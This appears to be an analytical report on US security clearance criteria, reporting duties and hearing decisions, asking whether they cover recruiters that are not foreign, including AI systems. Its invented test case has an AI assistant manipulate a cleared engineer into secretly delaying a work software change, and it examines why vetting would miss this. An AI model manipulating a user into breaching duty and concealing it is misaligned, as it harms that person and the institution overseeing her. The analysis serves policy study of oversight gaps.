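# US security clearance criteria and recruiters that are not foreign governments, including AI systems

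## How the United States decides who may hold a clearance

A security clearance is an official finding that a person may have access to classified information or hold a sensitive post in or for the United States government. Adjudicators, the officials who make that finding, weigh the person's record against the thirteen criteria in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The Director of National Intelligence signed SEAD 4 in December 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. A companion directive, SEAD 3, lists what clearance holders must report about themselves and about others.

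Much of the two directives concerns foreign governments and foreign contacts, and much of the rest concerns debt, misconduct and private matters that could expose someone to blackmail. These criteria suit cases in which a foreign spy service buys or pressures its sources. But a recruiter, in the broad sense, is any party, human or not, that deliberately brings a person to act against the duties of a trusted post. A domestic movement can be a recruiter, and perhaps an AI system can too, if a clearance holder talks to it every evening and it persuades her that a breach of duty would do good. Whether adjudicators would detect such a recruiter depends partly on how the rules are worded and partly on how adjudicators get their facts.

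### Who needs a clearance and who decides

The government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a reference sheet that Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND prepared for the government, describes Sensitive Compartmented Information as a set of compartments open to some Top Secret holders, rather than a fourth level. Clearance holders must also have a "need to know" the particular information for their work. President Clinton set this condition in *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which still underlies the system.

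The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) contains the full text of SEAD 4, which applies to "covered individuals", including government employees, service members, contractors, consultants and grantees. It does not apply to the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges appointed by the President. A covered individual need not handle classified information. A position counts as sensitive if its occupant could do material harm to national security, with or without access to such information. The rules therefore already account for insiders who do damage without leaking anything.

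The Director of National Intelligence writes clearance policy. *How We Work*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), identifies him as the government's Security Executive Agent, and his authority over clearances extends well beyond the intelligence agencies. Jay Clayton took over the post in 2026, according to The American Conservative's *Jay Clayton Sworn in as Director of National Intelligence*. Walsh and colleagues report that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of background investigations. A trained adjudicator in the sponsoring agency decides whether to grant the clearance, and one agency may accept a risk that another refuses.

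### From questionnaire to appeal

Nobody can apply for a clearance on her own initiative. An agency, or a contractor with the right approvals, must sponsor her, usually after a conditional job offer. She then fills in a long questionnaire and, for many posts, gives fingerprints. The familiar form is Standard Form 86. DCSA has begun to replace it with a Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which went to a first 2,500 users in late February 2026. That figure comes from ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the record of a committee on which officials and contractors meet. (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, chairs it.)

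The agency screens an applicant's answers against credit, citizenship, financial and law-enforcement databases. Based on the results, it may let her start work under an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time. An investigator then checks her answers against records and may interview her and people who know her. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA executive writes that investigations usually cover employment, finances, foreign contacts, travel, crime, drug use and "other personal circumstances". The same article cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114.

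The investigator's file goes to the adjudicator. Perry Russell-Hunter, director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told the advisory committee in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

Under Executive Order 12968, an agency that denies someone a clearance must explain its conclusion in writing, as fully as national security permits, and must provide the documents behind it within 30 days if the applicant requests them. The applicant may bring a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing, ask for a review, and appear in person before an authority other than the one that investigated them. The last appeal goes to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field, unless the agency head decides it personally. The agency head can also withhold any of these steps by certifying that it would reveal classified information.

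For contractors' staff, Russell-Hunter's office also reviews the government's statement of reasons. According to the ISOO minutes, it reviewed 1,024 statements over the previous year and rejected 90 for errors of fact or law.

### Continuous vetting and the change of May 2026

Clearance holders used to undergo a new background investigation every five to ten years. Continuous vetting, a system of automated checks, is replacing these investigations. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of information it searches: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and matters specific to the agency. The number and kind of checks depend on the risk of the post.

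On May 19, 2026, DCSA (2026) announced that periodic reinvestigations would end for contractor personnel in national security posts. They must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, counted from the date of their last one, whatever their level of eligibility. The Department of Energy had already made a similar change. Its representative told the advisory committee in March that the department no longer reinvestigates people on a fixed schedule, only when continuous vetting produces an alert or questionable information.

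Investigators used to visit clearance holders every five or ten years, whether or not anything looked wrong. Now something has to look wrong before an investigator comes. This should catch an arrest or a sudden debt much sooner. But if a lapse leaves no record in a database, the system depends on what the holder writes in her questionnaire, or on a report from her or a colleague.

### The standard of proof

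Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator may grant a clearance only if the evidence shows that doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States". Any doubt counts against the applicant, whereas a criminal court, which is deciding whether to take away someone's liberty, gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and Executive Order 12968 makes the decision discretionary.

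The order also requires a clearance holder to be a US citizen, with narrow exceptions, and to have a history that "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States". That history must also show honesty, discretion, dependability, strong character and good judgment, as well as "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". The word "foreign" does not appear in that passage. The order defines "foreign power" but not "allegiance", so on a plain reading a conflicting allegiance could be to a domestic cause, or to anything else a person is loyal to.

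Other parts of the 1995 text are narrower. Clearance holders must consent in advance to the release of bank, credit and travel records, and an agency may call on that consent in three situations:

- it has reasonable grounds to believe that the holder is disclosing secrets to a foreign power;
- it has credible information that she has run up excessive debt or has wealth that nothing explains;
- she had the capability and opportunity to disclose information that a foreign power is known to have obtained.

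Two of the three require a foreign power, and the other requires money.

The approval rate is 98 percent despite this strict standard, partly because of the whole-person concept, which requires an adjudicator to weigh all reliable information about a person, good and bad. SEAD 4 gives nine factors for weighing conduct: how serious it was; the circumstances, including whether the person knew what she was taking part in; how often and how recently it happened; her age and maturity at the time; whether she acted voluntarily; whether she has changed since; her motive; the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress; and the likelihood that it will happen again. The factors covering motive and exploitation are not limited to foreign involvement. The approval rate is probably also high because doubt can only arise from facts that reach the file, and most files contain little that raises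 it.

### Thirteen guidelines, each with its excuses

The criteria are (A) Allegiance to the United States, (B) Foreign Influence, (C) Foreign Preference, (D) Sexual Behavior, (E) Personal Conduct, (F) Financial Considerations, (G) Alcohol Consumption, (H) Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse, (I) Psychological Conditions, (J) Criminal Conduct, (K) Handling Protected Information, (L) Outside Activities, and (M) Use of Information Technology.

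Each of the thirteen guidelines briefly states a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. For Guideline G, which covers alcohol consumption, *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, gives drunk driving as an example of what raises the concern, and completed treatment or a long interval since the incident as examples of what eases it. An adjudicator weighs the two sets of conditions against each other and then considers the whole person.

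The lists are open-ended. Each begins with "include", and the executive order allows agencies to "investigate and consider any matter that relates to the determination". An adjudicator could therefore take a new form of influence seriously even if it is not on a list.

Under the whole-person concept, no single issue automatically disqualifies an applicant, as Walsh and colleagues write, but SEAD 4 still allows a refusal on a single criterion, even without a recent or repeated lapse. An adjudicator can also approve a clearance with a warning, or recommend an exception if the agency can manage the specific risk. When a problem arises with someone who already holds a clearance, the adjudicator considers whether she reported it herself, answered truthfully and sought help.

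### Whether the directives have changed since 2017

When the Department of Energy adopted SEAD 4, it judged that the directive did not differ substantively from the guidelines it replaced, which the government first issued in 1997. The department did not expect the new version to change the outcome of cases.

Neither SEAD 3 nor SEAD 4 appears to have been amended as of mid-2026. Walsh and colleagues, who finished their work in December 2025, treat the June 2017 version of SEAD 4 as the rule in force. ODNI still offers agencies its original SEAD 3 training kit, including the briefing *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, which gives June 12, 2017 as the effective date. When ODNI's representative described pending policies to the advisory committee in March 2026, she named one on insider threat information and one on clearances for certain personnel. She is not on record as mentioning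 a revision of either directive. None of these documents covers autumn 2026, so a later change is possible.

### An invented test case

In an invented case, an engineer born in the United States holds a Top Secret clearance and maintains software for a defense contractor. For months, she talks with an AI assistant at home on her own computer. A US company built and owns the assistant and hosts it in the United States, and no foreign intelligence service is involved. Nobody offers her money or threatens her, and the assistant never asks for a secret.

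1. The assistant wins her to a worry about public safety: the government, she comes to believe, is putting automated systems into service faster than anyone can test them.
2. It asks for a lawful favor. She writes to a legislator to urge stricter testing, and the letter contains nothing classified.
3. It asks her to delay a software change at work, without authority, and to say nothing about it.

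Nothing in the case turns on whether a program can want anything. It is enough that the requests come, and that they lead somewhere.

Three variants change the recruiter but keep the same steps. In the first, a foreign intelligence service secretly runs the assistant, but the engineer sees the same words. In the second, the messages come from a human whose nationality she does not know. In the third, the recruiter is a US campaign group.

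Continuous vetting would raise no alert at step 1, 2 or 3. The engineer has not traveled, borrowed, come into money or dealt with the police, and a lawful letter to a legislator is not a sign of risk in any of the seven categories. The variants would also raise no alert, unless US counterintelligence already knew of the foreign service's operation. Her consent to searches of her bank and travel records would not help, because none of the three grounds for searching them applies. She would not breach the duty in Executive Order 12968 to report people who seek unauthorized access to classified information, because the assistant has not sought such access.

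The standard of proof gives a different result, at least for step 3. Suppose she complies, a colleague notices the missing change, and the facts reach an adjudicator. A deliberate and concealed breach of duty by someone with a Top Secret clearance leaves plenty of room for doubt, and doubt is enough to revoke the clearance. The adjudicator does not have to determine who or what prompted her. The criteria are much harder to apply to steps 1 and 2. It would stretch the phrase "conflicting allegiance" a long way to apply it to a person who writes to a legislator out of worry about public safety. Her motive and the possibility that someone was exploiting her are factors in weighing conduct that already causes concern, but they do not turn a lawful letter into such conduct.

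All of this assumes that somebody finds out. The assistant has asked her to keep quiet, and one late software change looks like any other. If she filed her questionnaire a month before the first conversation, the next one will be due almost five years after that conversation.

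## The foreign influence criterion

An adjudicator who suspected that an outsider was trying to influence a clearance holder would turn first to Guideline B, Foreign Influence. Under this guideline, foreign contacts and interests, including business, financial and property interests, are a concern if they lead to divided allegiance. They are also a concern if they could allow someone to manipulate or induce the holder to help a foreign person, group, organization or government against US interests, or allow a foreign interest to coerce the holder.

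"Manipulate" and "induce" describe what happens to the engineer in the test case quite well. The trouble is the word "foreign".

### The nine conditions

The Department of Energy's reprint of SEAD 4 lists nine conditions under Guideline B that may disqualify a person. Eight of them use the word "foreign", though not always to describe the same thing.

| Condition | What may disqualify | What has to be foreign |
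|---|---|---|
| 7(a) | Contact, by any method, that heightens the risk of exploitation or pressure | The other person's citizenship or residence, and the risk |
| 7(b) | Ties that set the duty to protect information or technology against a wish to help someone by handing it over | The person, group, government or country she would help |
| 7(c) | Failure to report an association when the rules require it | The person, group, government or country |
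| 7(d) | Counterintelligence information indicating that her access may be an unacceptable risk | Nothing, on the wording |
| 7(e) | Sharing a home with someone, if that heightens the risk of inducement or pressure | The risk, but not the housemate |
| 7(f) | Substantial business, financial or property interests that expose her to influence | The country, or the owner or operator of the business |
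| 7(g) | Unauthorized association with a known or suspected agent, associate or employee of an intelligence entity | The intelligence entity |
| 7(h) | Signs that others are acting to make her more vulnerable to manipulation | The country they represent or belong to |
| 7(i) | Conduct that leaves her open to exploitation or coercion | The party that could exploit it |

Condition 7(a) covers contact "regardless of method", so exchanging messages counts as much as meeting in person. But the other party must be a person who is a citizen or resident of a foreign country, and a program has neither citizenship nor residence. Condition 7(b) covers only a wish to help by providing information or technology, and the assistant in the test case never asks for either.

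Condition 7(d), unlike the others, would let an adjudicator act on counterintelligence information about any recruiter, foreign or not, if read literally. There are two reasons to doubt this reading. The condition appears under the heading "Foreign Influence", below a paragraph that is wholly about foreign contacts. The US government also uses "counterintelligence" to mean work against foreign spying, sabotage and international terrorism, so the term itself arguably implies a foreign element.

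In *ISCR Case No. 23-00544* (2024), a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which decides contested clearances for contractors' staff, applied 7(d) together with 7(a), 7(c), 7(g) and 7(h). Many of the facts were also foreign, so a case that tested 7(d) alone would be more helpful. The applicant was an expert with five patents and a Top Secret clearance. A Chinese woman had contacted him through a dating site in 2018, and her first question was who employed him. He reported about 40 warning signs to the FBI, including an attempt to log into his phone. The agents told him to break off the relationship but never confirmed that she was a spy. He ended it, resumed it a few months later, married her and had a child with her. The judge considered him a loyal American but denied the clearance because the woman could use their son as leverage. The office's Appeal Board, which reviews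 its judges' decisions, upheld the denial.

### What counts as a foreign intelligence entity

Condition 7(g) depends on the term "foreign intelligence entity." SEAD 4 applies it to "foreign state or non-state organizations or persons", known or suspected, whose intelligence activities serve one of four purposes: to obtain US information, to hamper US intelligence collection, to influence US policy, or to disrupt US systems and programs. The definition expressly includes foreign security services and international terrorists.

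The rules cover more than hostile governments, so the usual complaint that they were written for such governments is not quite right. A terrorist network with no state behind it is a foreign intelligence entity, as is a private foreign company or a single foreign citizen conducting intelligence activities for one of the four purposes. The engineer's actions fit those purposes, since her letter to a legislator is an attempt to influence US policy and her delayed software change could disrupt a US system. It is still uncertain which recruiters the definition includes, and its grammar leaves some room for argument.

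On the narrow reading, "foreign" applies to the whole phrase, which then covers only foreign state organizations, foreign non-state organizations, and foreign persons. On the wide reading, "foreign" applies only to "state", so the phrase also covers non-state organizations and persons of any nationality. A US campaign group that secretly gathered information in order to change US policy would be a foreign intelligence entity on the wide reading.

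The narrow reading is much better. The term begins with "foreign", and both of the examples are foreign or international. An adjective placed before a pair like "state or non-state" also normally applies to both words. The wide reading would cover an American newspaper whose reporters cultivate secret sources to expose a government program, which is very unlikely to be what the drafters meant. SEAD 4's guideline on personal conduct refers to "a foreign intelligence entity or other individual or group", which suggests that the drafters could include domestic manipulators when they wanted to. The rule that any doubt must count against the applicant does not settle the definition, because it concerns whether a person should have access to secrets.

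Neither reading helps with the assistant itself, because both depend on the words "organizations or persons". SEAD 4 defines eight terms, but not "person" or "intelligence activities". An adjudicator could treat the assistant as a tool of the company that owns it. That company is an organization, but it is American, and in the test case it sells a product and conducts no intelligence activities.

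The criterion therefore has two separate gaps. It does not cover recruiters that are not foreign, and it does not cover recruiters that are neither people nor organizations. Extending it to domestic recruiters would close only the first gap. A program running on a rented server abroad, with no foreign organization directing it, would be foreign in a loose sense, but it would not be a foreign person or group under any of the nine conditions.

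### What judges count in a relationship

Hearing decisions show which features of a relationship matter in practice. In *ISCR Case No. 16-01100*, administrative judge Nichole Noel considered the case of a technician who met a Chinese citizen at a shopping mall in January 2012 and reported her to his security officer nine days later. Their friendship became an affair, and he learned that her husband served in the Chinese military and that her father had once worked for it. Because his contract involved China, his employer told him to choose between the relationship and the work.

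He signed a promise to have no more contact with her, but admitted at the hearing that he had intended to break it when he signed. They emailed each month on the date they had met, and spent time together in October 2012 before she went back to China. He lied about this contact on his clearance application and in an interview, and the truth came out only around a polygraph examination in February 2014. In his defense, he pointed out that she had never pried into his work and that nobody from China had ever approached him.

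That did not help him, because 7(a) concerns risk and does not require a request for secrets. Noel found that the affair had created a heightened risk of foreign exploitation and a potential conflict of interest, and that he had failed to report it fully. But she resolved the foreign influence concern in his favor because the contact had ended. The opening lines of her decision list foreign influence among the concerns he failed to mitigate, but her analysis and formal finding contradict this. She denied the clearance under the guidelines on personal conduct and sexual behavior. He had deceived his employer for a year and a half, broken a written promise, and confessed only when he had to.

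In a more recent case, *ISCR Case No. 23-01531*, Philip Katauskas (2026) considered a 52-year-old medical translator, born in Somalia and a US citizen since 2006, who wanted to work as a contract linguist. The applicant had met a Moroccan student through a dating website. He was in touch with her daily, sent her about $5,000 (by his first account), met her once in Turkey, and thought of retiring to Morocco to be with her. He broke off contact in autumn 2023 because, he said, he realized the relationship would affect his application.

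Katauskas resolved the foreign influence allegation about her in the translator's favor because the relationship had been over for almost two years by the hearing. He upheld one allegation about her, as personal conduct, because the translator had probably hidden her from the woman he lived with, and the secret had left him open to pressure. Katauskas also took the translator's history of romances with foreign women as a sign of future problems.

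In both decisions the judges gave weight to affection, to contact that continued over months or years, and to concealment. None of these depends on the other person's nationality, which determined only which guideline applied. If the translator's online girlfriend had lived in Ohio, the government could still have charged him with hiding the relationship, but it could not have alleged foreign influence. In both cases, ending contact resolved the foreign influence concern but not the concern about concealment.

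### How much the country matters

Under Guideline B, adjudicators should consider the country where a foreign contact is located, including whether it is known to target US citizens to obtain secrets and whether it carries a risk of terrorism. In practice, the government asks the judge to take official notice of State Department and intelligence reports about the country.

In the translator's case, the government conceded that its concern about Morocco rested on the relationship, not on conditions in the country. For Somalia, however, Katauskas found a heightened risk because of terrorism, instability and human rights abuses there. The translator's Somali ties were his former partner, a Somali citizen with a US green card, and stepchildren he had supported while they lived in Somalia. He had also passed about $52,000 through his bank account to build his former partner's house there. He said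 the money was hers. The foreign influence finding went against him because of these ties.

Ties to Russia count even more heavily against an applicant. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00341*, Benjamin Dorsey (2025) denied a clearance to a 62-year-old American who had lived in the United States all his life and had been cleared since 1991. He lived with a woman who had moved from Russia in 2010 and become a US citizen in 2018. She kept a Russian passport, and her mother and brother lived in Russia. He had met the mother once, in Italy, and had waved to the brother on a video call. He had reported all of this voluntarily and had told his partner he would go straight to the FBI if anyone threatened her family.

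Dorsey accepted that the man had reported promptly, and gave him partial credit for his deep ties to the United States. He dismissed the concern about two apartments that the partner owned in Russia, because they were worth little compared with the man's own wealth. But he found these points insufficient, reasoning that a person has natural ties to a longstanding partner's close family and that Russia would not hesitate to use them. Disclosure showed honesty but did not remove the risk. Dorsey did not fault the man's conduct. The case depended on the man's affection for his partner, but he would very probably have kept his clearance if the partner's mother had lived in Canada and the other facts had been the same.

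The personal tie can be much weaker than that. Mark Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00370*, denied a clearance to a 32-year-old who had left Russia at five and last visited at nine. The man exchanged greetings with his uncle once or twice a year and described himself as estranged from his father, whom he had last contacted in 2022. Harvey found no evidence that either relative worked for the Russian government. He also found against the man for answering "No" to a question about close or continuing foreign contacts. Harvey explained that a heightened risk is one greater than the normal risk of having a relative who lives under a foreign government. An applicant with ties to a hostile country, meaning one whose policies consistently threaten US national security, carries a "very heavy burden" of persuasion.

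The man's lawyer cited an opinion she had written as an administrative judge at the Department of Energy, in which she refused to consider allegations that named foreign relatives without explaining how those relatives heightened the risk. Harvey replied that the opinion did not bind him and that the government's statement of reasons did not have to include such an explanation. Judges at two agencies, applying the same directive, disagreed about how much the government must say beyond a relative's nationality. In Defense Department hearings, the directive is taken to presume a link between a proven tie and the security risk, so the government does not have to show that people with such ties betray secrets more often.

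The engineer talks to the assistant every evening, and Harvey noted that the Appeal Board treats contact every two or three months as frequent. The assistant has changed her mind on a matter of public safety and led her to act on her new view. By the guideline's measures of closeness, her tie is far stronger than the one between Harvey's applicant and his uncle. But an adjudicator would find that her contact is located in the United States and would have no country report to consult.

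### Foreign preference

Guideline B is mainly about what others might do to a person, while Guideline C, Foreign Preference, covers her own actions that indicate a preference for a foreign country over the United States. Examples are acquiring another citizenship, failing to report a foreign passport, taking a post in a foreign government or military, or declaring an intention to renounce US citizenship. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. The country matters here too, since concern about a preference can be mitigated if the country poses a low security risk.

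The foreign influence and foreign preference guidelines often arise together, but an applicant can mitigate one concern and not the other. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, found the foreign preference concern mitigated but denied the clearance for foreign influence. Charles Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, found both mitigated, along with a concern about outside activities, and granted the clearance.

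The broadest condition in Guideline C covers acting to serve a foreign person, group, organization or government in a way that conflicts with US national security interests. An American AI assistant is not foreign, so acting to serve it clearly does not meet this condition, just as it does not meet those in Guideline B. Even if a foreign intelligence service secretly ran the assistant, Guideline C would fit the case poorly, because an engineer who believes she is protecting the American public has shown no preference for another country.

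### The engineer under both guidelines

In the main version of the test case, Guidelines B and C produce nothing at step 1, when the assistant persuades her, and nothing at step 2, when she writes her letter. They also produce nothing at step 3, when she delays the software change and conceals it. That is a serious breach, but no foreign party is involved in it. (An assistant with a foreign owner would raise different questions.)

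The only possible exception is 7(d). If counterintelligence officers had learned and recorded that the assistant was steering cleared engineers, the wording of 7(d) would fit from step 1 onward, and an adjudicator could cite it. The engineer's lawyer would answer that the guideline concerns foreign influence, and would have the stronger argument.

If a foreign intelligence service secretly runs the assistant, the result reverses at all three steps, provided US counterintelligence finds out. Condition 7(h) fits best because it requires only signs that representatives of a foreign country are acting to make her more vulnerable, whatever she has done or known. Condition 7(d) also applies, and condition 7(g) covers the officers behind the program, whether or not software can be an "agent". At steps 1 and 2, she would have a good chance of keeping her clearance if she stopped the conversations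 and reported them as soon as she learned the truth. She never felt any loyalty to the foreign country, and ending contact was enough to settle the foreign influence concern in the technician's and translator's cases. At step 3, she has unknowingly harmed a US program for a foreign government's benefit, and her concealment would weigh against her separately.

Her state of mind is the same in both versions. A reasonable defense of treating them differently is that a foreign service has hostile aims and can ask for more later, and that Guideline B measures exposure to that danger. It was not meant to measure how easily someone can be persuaded.

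When the messages come from a human of unknown nationality, the outcome depends on proof. Under the standard in Harvey's decision, the burden passes to the applicant only after the government establishes a disputed fact by substantial evidence, which is more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance. A modest clue would therefore be enough. In online deception cases, the clue has often been where the money went. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2019) heard the case of an industrial engineer, cleared for 32 years, who had borrowed and sent about $65,670 to a woman in Nigeria whom he had never met in person. The government charged this as personal conduct. In a case that the Department of Defense (2018) published, a man sent about $20,000 to a male scammer in Ghana who he thought was a woman, and testified that he paid because the stranger would talk to him.

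Sometimes the only evidence that a contact is foreign is the applicant's belief. In one case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), the applicant listed a woman from an online romance as a foreign contact, although they had never met or spoken by video. In another, DOHA recorded that an extortionist who posed as a woman was in what the applicant "believes was the Philippines". The engineer has sent no money and has no belief about where her correspondent lives. Unless an investigator finds some sign of a foreign country, Guideline B does not apply to her at any step.

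The US campaign group is the only recruiter for which the result could depend on whether "foreign" in "foreign state or non-state organizations or persons" modifies only "state" or the whole phrase. If it modifies only "state", a group that collected information from cleared engineers to change US policy might count as a foreign intelligence entity, and the engineer's association with it would then fall under 7(g), most plausibly at step 3. The narrower reading, in which "foreign" modifies the whole phrase, is sounder, and it puts the group outside Guidelines B and C from the first conversation to the delayed software change.

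## The rules for reporting foreign contacts

An adjudicator can apply Guideline B only to known contacts, and most friendships become known only if the clearance holder or a colleague reports them. Most of the duties to report are in SEAD 3. Some apply only to contacts with foreigners, while others apply to anyone who tries to obtain secrets. The test case of the engineer depends largely on whether any of these duties cover a recruiter who wants her to do something and has no interest in what she knows.

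### Where the rules come from

The duty to report foreign contacts began as a defense against enemy spies. The White House's *Reporting Hostile Contacts and Security Awareness* (1985) was a directive meant to stop hostile intelligence services from stealing US information and technology. The National Security Council's *PDD-12* (1993), which SEAD 3 still cites among its authorities, was broader. According to *Security Awareness and Reporting of Foreign Contacts* (1993), a government summary of that directive, employees must report contacts with people "of any nationality" if somebody seeks illegal or unauthorized access to classified or sensitive information, or if the employee fears that a foreign entity is trying to exploit her.

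Despite its title, the 1993 rule therefore required government employees to report an American who sought secrets, but not one who exploited an employee for some other purpose. According to the same summary, contractors also had to report anyone who tried to compromise a cleared employee. Today's rules mostly resemble the narrower one for government employees.

### What each clearance holder must report

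ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) requires a covered individual to report a listed activity before she takes part in it or, failing that, as soon as possible after it starts. She reports to the agency that sponsors her clearance, which must analyze whether the activity poses a threat. A contractor's employee reports through her company's facility security officer. A covered individual who fails to report can lose her clearance.

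The duties build up by level of access:

- Section F applies to every covered individual. It covers unofficial foreign travel, contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity (the term that SEAD 4 also uses), personal ties to foreign nationals, and worrying conduct by other covered individuals.
- Section G applies to people with Secret or Confidential access. They must also report foreign citizenship and passports, attempts to get protected information from them, journalists who seek such information, arrests, serious debt, and treatment for alcohol or drugs.
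- Section H applies to people with Top Secret access. It repeats the duties in section G and adds foreign businesses, bank accounts and property, votes in foreign elections, the adoption of a child who is not a US citizen, large windfalls, marriages, live-in partners, and foreign roommates who stay more than 30 days.

The five-business-day reporting limit applies to changes in travel plans, according to Jones's *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a guide for the job site ClearedJobs.Net. Many clearance holders mistakenly believe that it applies to foreign contacts. Agencies may add stricter rules. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* gives the agency's clearance holders five days to report most events.

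Top Secret clearance holders must report a marriage or a live-in partner regardless of the partner's nationality. The duty to report a live-in partner applies when the two share "bonds of affection, obligation, or other commitment". The drafters evidently thought some purely American relationships were worth knowing about. But a live-in partner has to be a person, so these rules would require the engineer to report a boyfriend who moved in with her and not an assistant she has confided in every evening for months.

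### Personal ties to foreign nationals

Section F requires clearance holders to report two kinds of contact with foreign nationals. The first is a lasting relationship with someone the holder knows to be a foreign national, if the two share "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact". The second is any contact with a foreign national that involves "the exchange of personal information". Both must be reported regardless of how the two people met or keep in touch, and the directive expressly mentions the Internet. Limited or casual public contact does not have to be reported. After the first report, the holder must send an update only if the nature of the contact changes significantly.

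SEAD 3 does not define "personal information". Sean Bigley, then a security clearance lawyer, complained about this in ClearanceJobs, a news site for clearance holders. He argued that the phrase, read literally, could cover a credit card payment to a foreign shop or a chat about families on a cruise ship. He also worried that a large number of trivial reports would make it hard to spot the few contacts that posed a real risk.

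For contractors, DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2021) narrowed the phrase. An exchange of personal information was reportable only if it met three criteria:

1. The holder knows the foreign national's name and nationality, whether she learns them during the exchange or later.
2. She has given personal information that the public could not reasonably be expected to find and that she would not willingly make public.
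3. The contact recurs, or she expects it to.

This resolves Bigley's cruise ship example, and it also makes the duty to report depend on what the holder knows. ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees*, a 2017 leaflet, says holders need not ask people they meet at conferences about their citizenship unless the contact becomes "close and continuing".

That expression comes from Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the clearance questionnaire. Section 19 covers close or continuing contact within the past seven years with a foreign national to whom the applicant, or her spouse or live-in partner, is "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". In *'Bound by Affection, Influence, or Obligation'*, Jones found that the form defines only one term in this question, "foreign national". For each contact, the applicant must supply the person's name, citizenship, birth date, address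 and employer, the dates and frequency of contact, and any link to a foreign government or intelligence service.

Most holders will keep answering Section 19 for some time. The new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is due to replace the older forms for all vetting by September 2027, but the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) counted only slightly more than 300 of the new forms in the quarter that ended in June.

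Section 19 is broader than SEAD 3 in that it includes "influence" and "common interests". Jones gives the example of a hobbyist who has traded technical messages with the applicant for years without any personal warmth. The engineer's tie to the assistant is mainly one of influence, and her worry about untested systems is clearly a common interest. If the assistant were a foreign national, she would have to list it.

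Both the form and SEAD 3 define a foreign national as any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States. An AI assistant is not a US citizen, so only the word "person" excludes it. That word is enough, because details such as a birth date and an employer make sense only for a human being. The exclusion applies to software whoever owns it, so an assistant openly owned and run by a foreign company would not be a foreign national either, although a close tie to one of the company's foreign staff would be reportable.

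Jones argues that the authorities do not treat nationality as the trigger, and that the exposure a relationship creates is what matters. This is right about how adjudicators weigh a relationship they already know about, but wrong about reporting, because Section 19 and the two tests in section F apply only if the other party is a foreign national. If the other party is American, the question of bonds of affection does not arise.

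### Clauses that apply to any nationality

Other parts of the rules do cover Americans. The most important is in sections G and H, which require clearance holders to report "attempted elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement" to obtain classified information or other information that the law protects from disclosure. (Elicitation means drawing information out of someone, often without their noticing.) The duty applies "regardless of means" and does not mention foreigners, so the engineer would have had to report any attempt by the assistant to coax a secret out of her, even though it is a chatbot.

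Section F adds a duty to report on colleagues. It lists unwillingness to comply with rules, unexplained wealth, criminal conduct, misuse of government systems and several other signs. The broadest item, F.3.g, covers any activity that raises doubts about whether another covered individual should keep their eligibility, and it requires no foreign element. SEAD 3 also defines national security to include protection from "internal subversion" as well as from foreign aggression and terrorism. The section's stated purpose, protecting classified and other protected information, explains why holders must report but does not limit the items on the list. A late software change could therefore be reportable even though it reveals no information, and several listed items, such as excessive debt, reveal none either.

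F.3.g depends on colleagues to notice and report concerning behavior. In its training briefing on the directive, ODNI notes that after several espionage cases, co-workers said they had seen unusual behavior but had not known how or to whom to report it.

Contractors must also follow section 117.8 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose wording has changed. *Reporting Suspicious Contacts*, a page from DSS (now DCSA), quotes the old industrial security manual, which defined suspicious contacts to include efforts by any individual, "regardless of nationality", to obtain unauthorized access to classified information "or to compromise a cleared employee". The 1993 summary contains the same words. Compromising an employee need not involve secrets, and someone who persuades an engineer to breach her duty and conceal it has arguably compromised her.

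Those words are not in the current rule. eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the online text as of July 15, 2026, lists two kinds of suspicious contact that contractors must report:

- attempts by an individual of any nationality to get at classified information illegally or without authorization;
- attempts by an individual of any nationality to elicit information from a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that "an intelligence service of another country" may be trying to exploit her.

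The current text is broader than SEAD 3 on elicitation, because the information need not be classified. It is narrower than the old manual on exploitation, because a foreign intelligence service must be behind it. The list begins with "including", so a security officer could also treat an approach that isn't listed as a suspicious contact, but the text doesn't require the officer to consider one.

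DCSA's current advice to holders is looser. Its *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat* lists a "personal concern that you are a target of an attempted exploitation" among the events to report. The phrase does not specify who is doing the exploiting, but it appears in the middle of a passage on contact with people "of any foreign nationality", so a holder who reads the whole passage would naturally take it to mean foreigners. An engineer who felt that an American chatbot was using her could rely on this wording to report it, but it would be much harder to punish her for not reporting it.

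Cleared contractor facilities submitted more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports in fiscal year 2025, and DCSA identified about 2,900 incidents in them that involved foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). Email was the most common method of contact, at 30 percent. DCSA analyzed the reports for foreign collection and sorted the results by region. A report about a domestic recruiter could enter the same system, but it would not add to any of these figures.

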